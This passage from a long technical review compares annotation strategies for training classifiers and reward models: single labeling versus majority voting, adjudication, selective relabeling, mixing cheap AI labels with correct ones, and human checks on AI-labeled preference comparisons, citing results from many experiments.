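| Rule for extra votes | Accuracy, 12 datasets | AUC, 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
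| Equal relabeling | 73.7% | 0.770 |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% | 0.789 |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% | 0.809 |
| Both combined | 79.5% | 0.823 |

In the 12-dataset comparison, the label rule and the combined rule beat equal relabeling on every dataset. The model rule did slightly worse than equal relabeling on two.

According to Ipeirotis and colleagues, a model trained on wrong labels helps find them because a wrong label contradicts the correct labels of similar items, which makes the trees unsure in that region. They tested this explanation by having the trees score only items they had not trained on and, separately, by training the trees on the true labels. Both alternatives were much worse at improving the labels. The trees trained on true labels kept picking the same few items, because new votes never changed the trees.

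All of these rules start with three labels per item and differ in how they buy more. Sheng and colleagues left open whether labeling most items once and buying extra labels for a few would beat labeling every item once.

### Twelve thousand labels from real annotators

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested such a mixed plan on language tasks. They used existing datasets with several people's labels for each item, and simulated buying a label by drawing one of that item's labels at random. The budget was 12,000 labels, and items were free.

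The four tasks were detecting offensive language, judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), rating sentiment, and finding a question's answer in a news article. The three models trained for these tasks ranged from a small network on fixed word vectors to DeBERTa-XLarge, a language model with 750 million parameters. The small network could not do the question-answering task, which leaves 11 combinations of task and model.

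The mixed plan was to label 10,000 items once, train a model on them, buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose labels looked most likely to be wrong, take the majority, and train again. The best rule for choosing those items was to stop training when the score on separate validation data no longer improved, before the model could memorize wrong labels, and pick the items with the largest training loss. The table gives average scores across models.

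| Plan | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label on 12,000 items | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| Three labels on 4,000 items | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| One label on 10,000 items, two more on 1,000 of them | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| Reference labels on 12,000 items (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

Single labeling beat three votes in all 11 combinations. Much of the reason is in the last row, which shows that replacing every noisy label with the reference label for free would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points. Voting could recover at most part of that gain, and having 8,000 fewer items lowered the score by more.

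The setup even favored voting, because the reference label was often a majority vote of three or five people from the same dataset, and a three-vote majority would tend to match it.

Relabeling suspicious items produces small gains. They are 0.1 points on offensive language and 0.4 on inference, where the standard deviation across repeated runs is about 0.5. The gains are 0.7 points on sentiment and 0.6 on question answering, but the standard deviations there are about 1.5 and 4.5. A method that bought no extra labels, and instead added a network layer that learns which classes people tend to confuse, did as well on the first two tasks. It scored 81.8 on offensive language and 59.2 on inference, but fell slightly behind plain single labeling on sentiment.

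The selection rule seems to matter. In a separate test with a mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues picked the 1,000 items to relabel at random and got lower scores than with single labeling on all four tasks. On sentiment, where they checked the choices, 57% of the items they picked with the loss rule had a wrong label, so over 40% of the extra votes went to labels that were already right. Relabeling 2,000 items out of 8,000 worked better on sentiment than the default of 1,000 out of 10,000, but they didn't run that comparison on the other tasks.

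### Why the two studies disagree

Voting often beat single labeling with decision trees and always lost to it with language models. The amount of noise accounts for part of the difference. Sheng and colleagues reported most of their results at a rater accuracy of 0.6, where a single label is worth 0.04 of a clean one. Chen and colleagues also ran a sentiment test with artificial errors in 20% of labels, and single labeling won by 56.6 to 55.2. Labeling new items also worked better in the mushroom run with a rater accuracy of 0.8, so the studies' results agree where their noise levels are closest.

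Preparation cost is a second reason. Chen and colleagues compared 12,000 singly labeled items with 4,000 triply labeled ones, which is fair only if items are free. If the same budget must also pay for preparing items, both plans have to drop some, but the voting plan drops a smaller share.

Neither reason explains why voting did better in some runs where items were free. The type of learner probably does. A decision tree divides the training data into smaller and smaller groups, and in a group of a few items one wrong label can determine the prediction. Chen and colleagues trained networks in small steps on top of word representations learned from large amounts of text, so a wrong label is more likely to average out against similar items. Their smallest network also did better with single labels, so the effect doesn't depend on a large model.

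The tasks differ too. A tree can learn the mushroom task perfectly from a few hundred clean labels, while the language models were still improving between 4,000 and 12,000 items. Neither study trained both kinds of learner on the same labels, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

A reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model, so Chen and colleagues' learners are the closer match. But their noise levels and their assumption that items are free may not fit a given project, and a team with very noisy raters or expensive prompts has less reason to rely on their result.

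### More votes on the same items

Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, increased the number of labels per item while keeping the number of items fixed. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 ambiguous language items in three sets, each item with 100 human labels. For every number from 1 to 100, they drew that many labels per item, fine-tuned five language models, and averaged the results over ten random draws. The experiment is not budget-matched, since 100 labels per item cost 100 times as much as one, but it shows what redundancy can achieve when it doesn't reduce the number of items labeled.

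The best score exceeded the worst by an average of 3, 11 or 18 points, depending on the set. On the set with the smallest gain, two of the models, BERT and DistilBERT, scored highest with three labels per item and got worse with more.

Even these gains came mostly from cleaner test labels rather than better learning. Kadasi and Singh built the test labels from the same number of votes as the training labels, so a model trained on more votes was also tested on cleaner labels. When they scored every model against all 100 votes, accuracy hardly changed with the number of training votes, apart from a few cases. But the models had already trained on hundreds of thousands of similar items, so they may have had little to learn from about 1,200 more, however those were labeled.

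Kadasi and Singh also examined how extra votes change how hard an item is for a model. They sorted items by how confident the model was in the recorded label during training and how much that confidence fluctuated. On two of the datasets, more than 60% of the category changes between one vote and ten were from ambiguous to easy, and votes beyond the tenth added little. On the third, many items became harder, and with BERT about 80% of the changes were from easy to ambiguous. More votes can thus replace a clear, learnable label with a less predictable one.

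### Cancelling votes that would not matter

Teams that already buy many votes per item can try to save money by dropping some. *Minority Reports* tests whether a platform can predict which votes will disagree with the final majority ("minority reports") and cancel them before they are cast. It uses about 1.04 million answers from professional annotators, five to twelve per question, to simple questions about people in street photographs, such as whether someone is on a bicycle.

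Only 4.2% of the answers disagreed with the majority. The image was the best predictor of disagreement, followed by the individual worker. The risk of disagreement fell slightly at first as a worker went longer without a break, then rose.

After a 36-hour observation period, the policy fits a model that predicts the risk of dissent and updates it every hour. It cancels a planned vote if the predicted risk is high, the question already has at least three usable votes, and less than 20% of those votes dissent. In a simulation on the recorded answers, it cut 35% of the votes and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cutting the same share at random preserved fewer majority labels. With daily updates, the policy could cut only about 13% of the votes.

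Each answer took 0.9 seconds on average, so the saving came to 92 hours of work. Comparing two long responses takes far longer, so the same percentage cut would save much more money. But the policy keeps at least three votes per question, so a team that buys three votes per comparison would save nothing. The policy would also save less where raters often disagree, because it keeps more votes on questions with a large minority.

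The simulation measures quality by agreement with the full vote, so cancelling a dissenting vote never counts as a loss. But if most raters share a mistake, the predicted dissenters are the people who would have been right, and cancelling their votes to save money removes the only sign of the mistake.

### What simulated raters leave out

In Sheng and colleagues' simulations, raters make errors at random on each item, so a second label always adds new evidence. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), which proposes a rule for choosing suspicious items, similarly treats asking the same expert again as equivalent to asking another annotator. This is reasonable if the first error was a lapse of attention, but an expert who has misunderstood the guidelines will probably give the same answer twice. The paper lists annotator bias, item difficulty and correlated noise among the factors that affect real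 errors.

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers on Upwork to test how selection rules perform when labels contain human mistakes. For each of three datasets, nine or ten workers labeled the same 3,000 texts. Their average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on film genres. Accuracy varied widely among workers, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on news and 24 on film genres.

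The experiment then compared eight rules for spending a fixed budget, with more accurate workers charging more. Two rules that bought several workers' labels for the same item tended to beat two that chose the single best worker for each item. No rule was best on all three datasets, and one best-worker rule matched the relabeling rules on news but came last on film genres. The test was narrow because every run began with 500 clean labels and each of the ten rounds had a budget of only 100 units. Workers charged from 1 to 10 units per label, so picking them at random would buy only about 18 labels per round.

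Totakura and colleagues counted 89 texts among the 3,000 news items that all ten workers got wrong, along with 36 among the complaints and 16 among the film plots. If ten workers with an average accuracy of 74% made independent mistakes, and all texts were equally hard, the expected number among 3,000 news items would be about 0.004. A majority vote can't correct any of the 89, and a rule that looks for disagreement would miss those on which the workers all chose the same wrong topic. The reference labels for some of these texts may be wrong, since ten people disagreed with each one, but more votes from the same pool could not settle whether the workers or the labels are right.

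## Experiments that spend the budget on adjudicated or higher-quality labels

Adjudication gives a team more accurate labels on fewer items. Dligach and colleagues tested whether this trade is worthwhile, using real annotators' labels and a real project's costs. The task was to decide which sense of a verb a sentence uses, such as whether "call" means to phone someone or to name something. The labels came from OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, and covered 66,228 instances of the 215 most frequent verbs, which averaged 4.7 senses each.

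OntoNotes includes the labels of both annotators and the adjudicator, so the researchers could simulate both single labeling and adjudication. They trained a classifier on the first annotator's labels for single labeling and on the final labels for adjudication. Each label cost $0.0833 and each adjudication $0.10. Because annotators disagreed on 14% of instances, labeling an instance twice and adjudicating any disagreement cost $0.1805 on average.

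They trained a separate classifier for each verb, raised the budget a dollar at a time, and tested on held-out instances with adjudicated labels. The table shows average accuracy when the budget was just enough to label every training instance once. For the last row, they spent less than half of that budget.

| Training labels | Share of instances covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 100% | 82.99% |
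| Two labels, disagreements adjudicated | 46% | 81.13% |
| Two labels, disagreements discarded | 43% | 80.78% |
| Single labels on as many instances as adjudication covers | 46% | 80.21% |

At equal cost, single labeling was 1.9 points more accurate than adjudication, and its average over the verbs was higher at every budget. It matched the best adjudicated score with about 60% of the money. With the same number of instances, adjudicated labels were about one point better, in line with the 0.5 to 1.5 points Chen and colleagues gained from error-free reference labels.

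The third row tests a proposal by Beigman and Klebanov to label everything at least twice and discard whatever the annotators disagreed on, much as Wang and colleagues later did with some comparisons. Beigman and Klebanov worried that annotators might lean toward one answer on hard cases and teach the classifier to do the same. Discarding disagreements was the worst use of the full budget, and single labeling matched it with about 52% of the money. Dligach and colleagues argue that hard cases usually show a classifier where one sense ends and another begins, so a team that discards them loses useful examples it has already paid to label twice.

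The approximation from probability theory predicts this result well. The first annotator agreed with the final label 93% of the time, so a single label is worth 0.86², or 0.74, of a clean one. If adjudicated labels count as clean, single labeling should match them with 62% of the budget, and the measured figure was about 60%. Some of this close match is luck, since the approximation assumes two possible labels and these verbs have nearly five senses each.

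### Why the verb result may not carry over

Only 7% of the first annotator's labels differed from the final ones, so adjudication had little to correct. Full processing added $0.0972 per instance, or about $1.39 per corrected label, the price of 17 new labels.

With less accurate raters, the same arithmetic favors adjudication. Suppose there are two possible labels, raters are right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the adjudicator is right 90% of the time and costs as much as 1.2 labels per item reviewed. Two raters then disagree on 42% of items, the finished labels are 87% accurate, and each item costs as much as 2.5 labels on average. Adjudication therefore yields 0.22 of a clean label for the price of one label, compared with 0.16 for single labeling. It remains better until the adjudicator costs more than about 3.3 labels per item reviewed. With raters who are right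 80% of the time, single labeling is better again, yielding 0.36 compared with 0.31 for adjudication.

The verb instances were also free. By the approximation, adjudication would have been the better purchase if an instance had cost more than about $0.19 to prepare, or 2.3 times the price of a label. Dligach and colleagues note that double annotation may be more suitable when unlabeled data costs money.

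Adjudication did worse even though the adjudicator cost only 1.2 times as much as an annotator, and it would have done worse still with a more expensive adjudicator of the same skill. But at that price the adjudicator was probably a slightly more experienced annotator, so the experiment doesn't show what a specialist with different knowledge could correct. It also couldn't measure the correction of shared mistakes, because whenever both annotators gave the same wrong answer, that answer became the reference.

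Double annotation also improved the single labels it was compared with. OntoNotes used agreement rates to find and revise unclear sense definitions, and removed annotators whose agreement was consistently below average. A team that labels everything once from the start has no agreement rates, which is another reason to follow Dorner and Hardt's advice and label a small sample several times first.

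### Mutation names that one reader misses

Adjudicated labels have a much larger advantage when annotators' typical mistake is overlooking something. *Single versus Multiple Annotation for Named Entity Recognition of Mutations* (Martinez Iraola and Jimeno Yepes, 2021) used abstracts about colorectal cancer. Two domain experts independently marked the genetic mutations mentioned in each abstract, then resolved their differences. In the 1,331 training sentences, one expert marked 1,312 mentions, while the agreed version contained 1,543, so that expert missed at least 15% of the mentions.

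BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, reached an F-score of 76.0 when trained on the agreed labels and 67.9 when trained on one expert's labels. Most of the loss was in recall, the share of true mutation mentions the model found, which fell from 76.1% to 63.3%. Precision, the share of reported mentions that were right, fell from 76.1% to 73.4%.

This comparison uses the same sentences in both arms, so the agreed labels cost at least twice as much. The extra money could have paid for single labels on another 1,331 sentences or more, and the study didn't test whether that would have closed the eight-point gap. More sentences would help with mentions that readers occasionally skip. But if most readers skip a kind of mention more than half the time, more single labels would train the model to skip it too.

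Martinez Iraola and Jimeno Yepes also tested a cheaper plan in which only some sentences got the agreed labels. One rule picked the sentences on which a model was least confident, and another picked those most similar to sentences a model had got wrong on a small held-out set. The table gives BioBERT's F-score.

| Sentences upgraded to agreed labels | Chosen at random | Least confident | Similar to known errors |
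|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 200 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| 500 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| All 1,331 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

Upgrading 100 well-chosen sentences, 7.5% of the total, recovered about a third of the gap. About a third of the 100 least confident sentences contained an annotation error, compared with 16% of sentences picked at random. At 500 sentences, the confidence rule had selected 68% of the sentences with errors and the similarity rule 48%. The similarity rule still gave a model that was one point better, but that difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Both rules also needed some agreed labels to start with, which the team has to pay for.

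### Cheap labels first, correct labels last

A team can mix labels of different quality in one dataset. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) split a fictitious budget between correct labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10 each. The tasks were binary classifications, such as judging whether an answer to a question is right. The unreliable labels came from a small language model with half a billion parameters, so the experiment involved no human raters. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the unreliable labels and then on correct labels for different items.

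The best way to divide the money depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64:** the best plan bought only cheap labels. The team could afford so few correct labels that they taught the model little.
- **From $256 to $512:** a mixture was best. The cheap labels brought the model close to the most it could learn from them, after which a dollar did more good when spent on correct labels.
- **From about $1,024:** the best plan bought only correct labels, because there were enough of them to train the model without help.

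These figures are averages over five tasks. Mallen and Belrose also reported the best accuracy at each budget for three of the tasks. The last column is calculated from their label shares.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Share of money spent on cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
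| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

At $1,025 the best mixture still contained some cheap labels, but they took only about 4% of the money, so the boundary between the second and third regimes is blurry. Accuracy also depended on the price of cheap labels. When they cost $0.50 each, a budget of $257 gave 63% accuracy with this method instead of 77%.

The approximation would not have predicted the third regime. If the cheap labels are 70% accurate, as they were in a related test, a dollar buys either ten of them, worth 1.6 clean labels, or one clean label. By the approximation, the team should never switch to clean labels. Switching probably helps because the small model's mistakes follow patterns, which the larger model can learn along with the correct answers. Mistakes that human raters share also follow patterns. Careless human mistakes do so less, so cheap human labels might stay useful at larger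 budgets, but the experiment didn't test that.

The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model before it produced any cheap ones. At $1 each, those labels would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. This doesn't matter if the small model only stands in for some other source of cheap labels, but a team that planned to copy the method would have to pay for the correct labels.

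Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8B model's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten, so cheap labels did not help it at any budget tested. The researchers caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the model's earlier training may have made the task unusually easy. Even so, the results suggest that the first two regimes move to smaller budgets as models grow, so correct labels are more attractive for a larger model at a given budget.

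This assumes the model already has the relevant knowledge and fine-tuning only has to bring it out. Pretraining on large amounts of text may well cover the answer to a science question, but it is less likely to cover how a particular company wants its assistant to weigh brevity against completeness, and a handful of reviewers' labels may not be enough to convey that.

*TWIX* (2026) is a system for extracting relations from biomedical text. Training it first on lower-grade "silver" and "bronze" annotations and then on "gold" ones gave better precision than mixing gold and silver in the final stage, and recall did not change. *ACT as Human* (2025) had a model criticize its own labels and used that criticism to choose which ones a person should check. When the checking budget equaled the share of wrong labels, there was still a small loss in accuracy because the self-criticism missed some errors.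 Adding a 10% buffer nearly removed that loss on four of six datasets.

### A small adjudicated set for tuning

A team can also keep its best labels out of training and use them to choose between models. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. Their training set had more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. Three retina specialists graded another 3,737 images, a set about 0.22% the size of the training set, first separately and then by discussion until they agreed. The team used these images only to choose settings such as the image resolution and the network design.

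The finished system separated moderate or worse disease from milder cases with an AUC of 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier system. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a significant improvement, but the finished system also used a larger training set, sharper images, a newer network, and a combination of ten models. Sharper images alone raised the old system's AUC from 0.942 to 0.960. Nobody tuned the same system on ordinary grades for comparison, so the adjudicated set's share of the gain is unknown. The researchers left the effect of adjudicated training labels to future work.

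The study gives better evidence that adjudicated labels make it easier to tell which model is better. In a separate test set, the specialists' majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that they recognized after discussion. Raising the image resolution improved the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by only about 0.01 when measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades. A model that detects a tiny lesion is probably marked wrong when the specialists overlooked it, so scoring against the majority vote understates the value of sharper images.

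Dorner and Hardt's theorem supports collecting one label per test item unless label errors favor the worse classifier. This case is one of the exceptions, because the errors were systematic. When three ophthalmologists voted on the same images, 36% of the disagreements with the adjudicated grade came from missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% from marks such as dust on the lens. Dust on a lens appears in many images, so graders can repeat the same mistake.

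### Human experts and ordinary annotators since 2025

The recent experiment closest to Mallen and Belrose's compares the quality of labels from a real expert and real ordinary raters, but it does not measure price or match the groups on cost. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the crowdworker and student groups, three people labeled each sentence, and the majority decided.

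The simpler task was to identify which aspects of the restaurant a sentence expressed an opinion on, and whether the opinion was positive. The harder task also required marking the exact words that named the aspect. The table shows the F1 scores of a fine-tuned Llama model on 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labeled.

| Source of training labels | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
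| Crowdworkers, majority of three | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students, majority of three | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Across the four training methods tried on each task, expert labels beat crowd labels by 0.1 to 1.3 points on the simpler task and by 5 to 13 points on the harder one. Paying an expert more than a few times the crowd price would be hard to justify on the simpler task, but could be reasonable on the harder one, depending on how much the same money would improve results if spent on labeling more sentences.

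The three crowd labels for each sentence cost about £0.41 in total, but Donhauser and colleagues give no price for the expert, a doctoral student who spent several hours checking existing labels. The student had helped curate the original dataset and changed or removed only 7% of its annotations. The cost of creating those original labels would have to be added to the expert's.

Redundancy proved useful in the same study. Two students misread the instructions and labeled aspects neutral when the sentence didn't mention them. In two of the five batches, agreement among the students on the simpler task fell to about 50%. Models trained on the students' majority labels still scored close to those trained on the expert's labels, probably because the other two votes outweighed the misreading. With single labeling, the mistake would have affected a student's whole share of the data.

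An expert's label can also contain more information than an ordinary annotator's correct label. In *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated annotators outlining structures in images of abdominal surgery. Medical annotators could name each organ and tissue, while non-medical annotators could only tell organs, tissue and tools apart. Adding one medical annotator improved the model's score by up to 9.3%, and adding three non-medical annotators by up to 6.9%. Real non-medical annotators would also make mistakes, so the simulation probably overstates the value of their labels.

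*From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025), another medical study, trained a method designed for noisy labels on one expert's outline per image. This method scored higher on two datasets than one trained on all four experts' outlines for half as many images, although the four-expert labels cost twice as much. Because the training methods also differed, the result can't be credited to the labeling plan alone.

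Matched experiments are scarce partly because few researchers record costs. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that studies of medical images rarely report labeling time per image and almost never report the cost of a full labeling pass in comparable units. Even *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), which fixes a budget, divides it among domain experts and has no ordinary raters for comparison.

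### Subjective comparisons

All of these experiments score a model against reference labels. On questions of taste, the choice of reference labels can determine which spending plan scores higher. If a senior reviewer labels the test comparisons, a reward model trained on that reviewer's labels has an advantage because it has learned the same preferences. A model trained on ordinary raters' labels may lose points for preferences that many users share.

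In the verb experiment, the test labels were adjudicated, which should have favored adjudicated training data. Single labeling still did better, which makes the result more convincing. But in the restaurant experiment, the expert followed the same conventions as the people who labeled the test set, including conventions about exactly which words to mark. Some of the expert's lead on the harder task may come from those shared conventions.

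A senior reviewer and ordinary raters can also agree on most subjective items, which limits what review can change. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a domain expert labeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Adjudicating only the split items would therefore have covered most of the disagreements between the expert and the majority. After correcting for chance, the expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more often than they agreed with one another (0.65 against 0.47). But it's unclear from the study whether the expert was right where they disagreed with the majority or had a different threshold for what counts as hateful.

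Adjudication has no clear purpose when the goal is to predict what people in general prefer, because nobody's answer counts more than anyone else's. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested a version of this goal by having a model predict how a panel of raters would vote on items from three collections of emotional dialogue. Spreading a fixed number of labels evenly over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

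## Reward models trained on more, cleaner or selectively checked labels

Most of the learners so far sorted items into fixed classes. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, and varied both the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels. They could do more than 12,000 training runs because each reward model was small. The model turned an embedding of a prompt and response (a list of numbers that summarizes the text) into a score. The prompts came from two public collections by the AI company Anthropic, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness.

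The researchers simulated all the labels. They treated a published reward model's scores as the truth and simulated a rater who picks the truly better response with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two true scores and β is the rater's skill. The simulated rater therefore makes most of its mistakes on close comparisons, as people probably do. Six values of β gave error rates from 5% to 38%. To grade a trained reward model, the researchers used it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then looked up the true score of the chosen response.

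### Two ways to learn from a comparison

The Bradley-Terry model was compared with a classification model, which splits each comparison into two training examples, the chosen response labeled "won" and the rejected response labeled "lost". The classification model learns to predict from a single response whether it won, and this prediction is the response's score.

With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry models did better than the classification models when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classification models held up better as errors increased. The 10% figure is rough because the nearest error rates tested were 9% and 14%.

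Sun and colleagues didn't test why the Bradley-Terry model leads when labels are clean, but a plausible reason is that it uses the pairing. If a good response loses to an excellent one, the classification model learns to treat the good response as a loser, while the Bradley-Terry model learns only to score it below the excellent one. Cleaner labels don't help the classification model here, because the label "lost" is already correct.

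The Bradley-Terry model's weakness with noisy labels is harder to explain. The simulated rater prefers A with probability sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with every score multiplied by β. The model's assumption about raters therefore holds exactly at every noise level, so the weakness must come from fitting a network to a limited number of labels. A classification model may cope better because it averages over all the opponents a response could have met. This keeps its predictions closer to one half, and a wrong label changes the model less when its prediction is unsure than when it is confident. The researchers used the same training settings for every run and expected tuning to improve the results, so tuning might move the crossover.

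They then fixed β at 1, where 28% to 30% of the labels are wrong, and trained on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The classification models did better at every size and improved more steadily as the number of comparisons grew. So buying more single labels kept helping even at that error rate.

Changing the training method requires no extra labels, while raising label accuracy from 70% to 90% by voting would take nine or more labels per comparison. A team that expects noisy single labels should probably try a classification model before it pays for votes, although Sun and colleagues didn't train on voted labels. Their experiment also covers only random errors. The same reward model supplied the labels and the grades, so the simulated raters shared no bias.

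### Comparisons that are easier to judge

Label accuracy depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the raters. Suppose the true scores of the responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with spread σ, and β measures a rater's skill. Sun and colleagues calculate that the rater is right on 67.5% of random pairs when β × σ is 1, and on 77.8% when it is 2. Doubling the spread therefore improves the labels as much as doubling the rater's skill, and more than taking a majority vote of three of the original raters, which would reach 75% at best.

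Comparing responses to different prompts can widen the spread. The rater judges whether one answer suits its question better than another answer suits a different question. The researchers prove that this raises average label accuracy for a broad family of score distributions. In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 such comparisons did better than those trained on the usual same-prompt comparisons.

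To find the source of the gain, they built two artificial datasets from ten responses per prompt. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, and the other paired the best with the worst. When the paired responses were similar in quality, training on ordinary same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a lot. Cross-prompt comparisons made little difference when the paired responses differed widely. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close in quality as the artificially similar ones, so a team that samples two responses at random may be spending much of its budget on labeling pairs of nearly equal quality.

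A simulated rater can easily compare scores across prompts, but a person would have to read two prompts instead of one and may not be able to decide whether a good poem is better than a good proof. Pairing responses from models of different strength would also widen the spread, but Lambert reports a preference for responses from the model being trained.

### Millions of public comparisons and a few human labels

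*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used labels that contain real mistakes. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. AI systems had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of them. Preparation was nearly free because the comparisons already existed. The team had first tried to generate new responses but could not afford to do so at that scale.

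Checking had two stages. The first covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds, and each round had the same parts:

- Human annotators labeled some comparisons, using search engines and language models for help but making the final decision themselves.
- The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labeled comparisons and tested it on the human-labeled ones.
- They looked for unchecked comparisons similar to the ones the reward model got wrong, fetching up to eight for each mistake. Where it was right but unsure, they fetched fewer.
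- A group of language models labeled the fetched comparisons, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons and involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a comparison if its recorded label matched this model's ranking and either the best first-stage reward model's ranking or the language models' verdict.

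Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting set gave almost no gain. In a separate test, a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, whose reward models kept improving with more labels even when nearly a third were wrong. The results probably differ because the simulated mistakes in that study were random, while the labels in public datasets come mostly from AI systems, which can repeat the same mistake across millions of comparisons. The simulation was also smaller, stopping at 40,000 comparisons.

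Checked data worked much better. In the final training run of an early version, a reward model with 8 billion parameters overtook the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged about 73.5 across six benchmarks. It did so after about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of a 16-million-comparison mixture.

The 290,000 figure is misleading as a budget because it is a point on a training curve. Those comparisons had also passed a filter that the team needed its human labels to build. The paper reports that fewer than 500,000 comparisons had full human checking. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which suggests the number was closer to 100,000.

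The paper's budgeting example also underestimates the cost. It divides $50,000 among 50,000 human labels at an assumed $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05, and automatic filtering of several million more comparisons at $0.01. The human and AI labels alone cost $50,000, which leaves nothing for the filtering.

### Better labels or better pairs

A filter removes wrong labels, but it also changes which comparisons the reward model sees. Liu and colleagues ran several versions of the first stage that help to separate these two effects. The table gives average benchmark scores.

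| Training data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons with their original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected comparisons flipped and added back | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels and human-guided AI | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected comparisons flipped and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

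Filtering doesn't change the labels it keeps, so the 6.8-point gain from the first row to the fourth comes from dropping comparisons whose labels looked wrong, even though the reward model then trains on less data. Flipping the labels of the dropped comparisons and putting them back adds another 4 points.

The last row uses nearly the same comparisons as the first, but with corrected labels, so the 10.8-point difference between them is mostly due to label quality. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the annotators discarded comparisons they could not decide and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. Benchmarks also tend to contain clear-cut comparisons, which would favor a reward model trained this way.

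The table doesn't show whether searching for comparisons similar to the reward model's mistakes was worthwhile. Testing this would take another run in which the team labeled randomly chosen comparisons just as carefully.

Flipping gained 4 points when human labels guided the process and 0.3 when AI worked alone. The researchers also asked people to judge samples of the comparisons flipped in the second stage. People agreed with 92% of the flips chosen jointly by the team's own two reward models, and with 88% of those chosen by the one trained only on human labels. They agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips chosen by two older reward models. The researchers could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole collection, so AI filtering without people may do better now than it did in the table.

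These results show that expert-quality labels are useful beyond the items they cover, because they can train a checker to review millions of cheap labels. The approximation that converts noisy labels into an equivalent number of clean ones leaves out this benefit. But the checker would also repeat any mistake the annotators shared, on a much larger scale.

### AI labels first and human checks second

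Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let AI label everything and sent people only the doubtful cases. Their method works in steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) labels every comparison from a short description of the task.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. For each comparison, the researchers subtract the score of the rejected response from the score of the chosen one, and sort all comparisons by this gap.
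3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, so the method trusts it. If it trusts labels with a gap above 3, for example, it treats those with a gap below −3 as mistakes and flips them without asking anyone. It sets the boundary where the sorted gaps bend sharply.
4. People label comparisons starting from that lower boundary, where the reward model and the AI label conflict less strongly.
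5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look reliable. The most doubtful AI labels stay out.
6. The cycle returns to step 2. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

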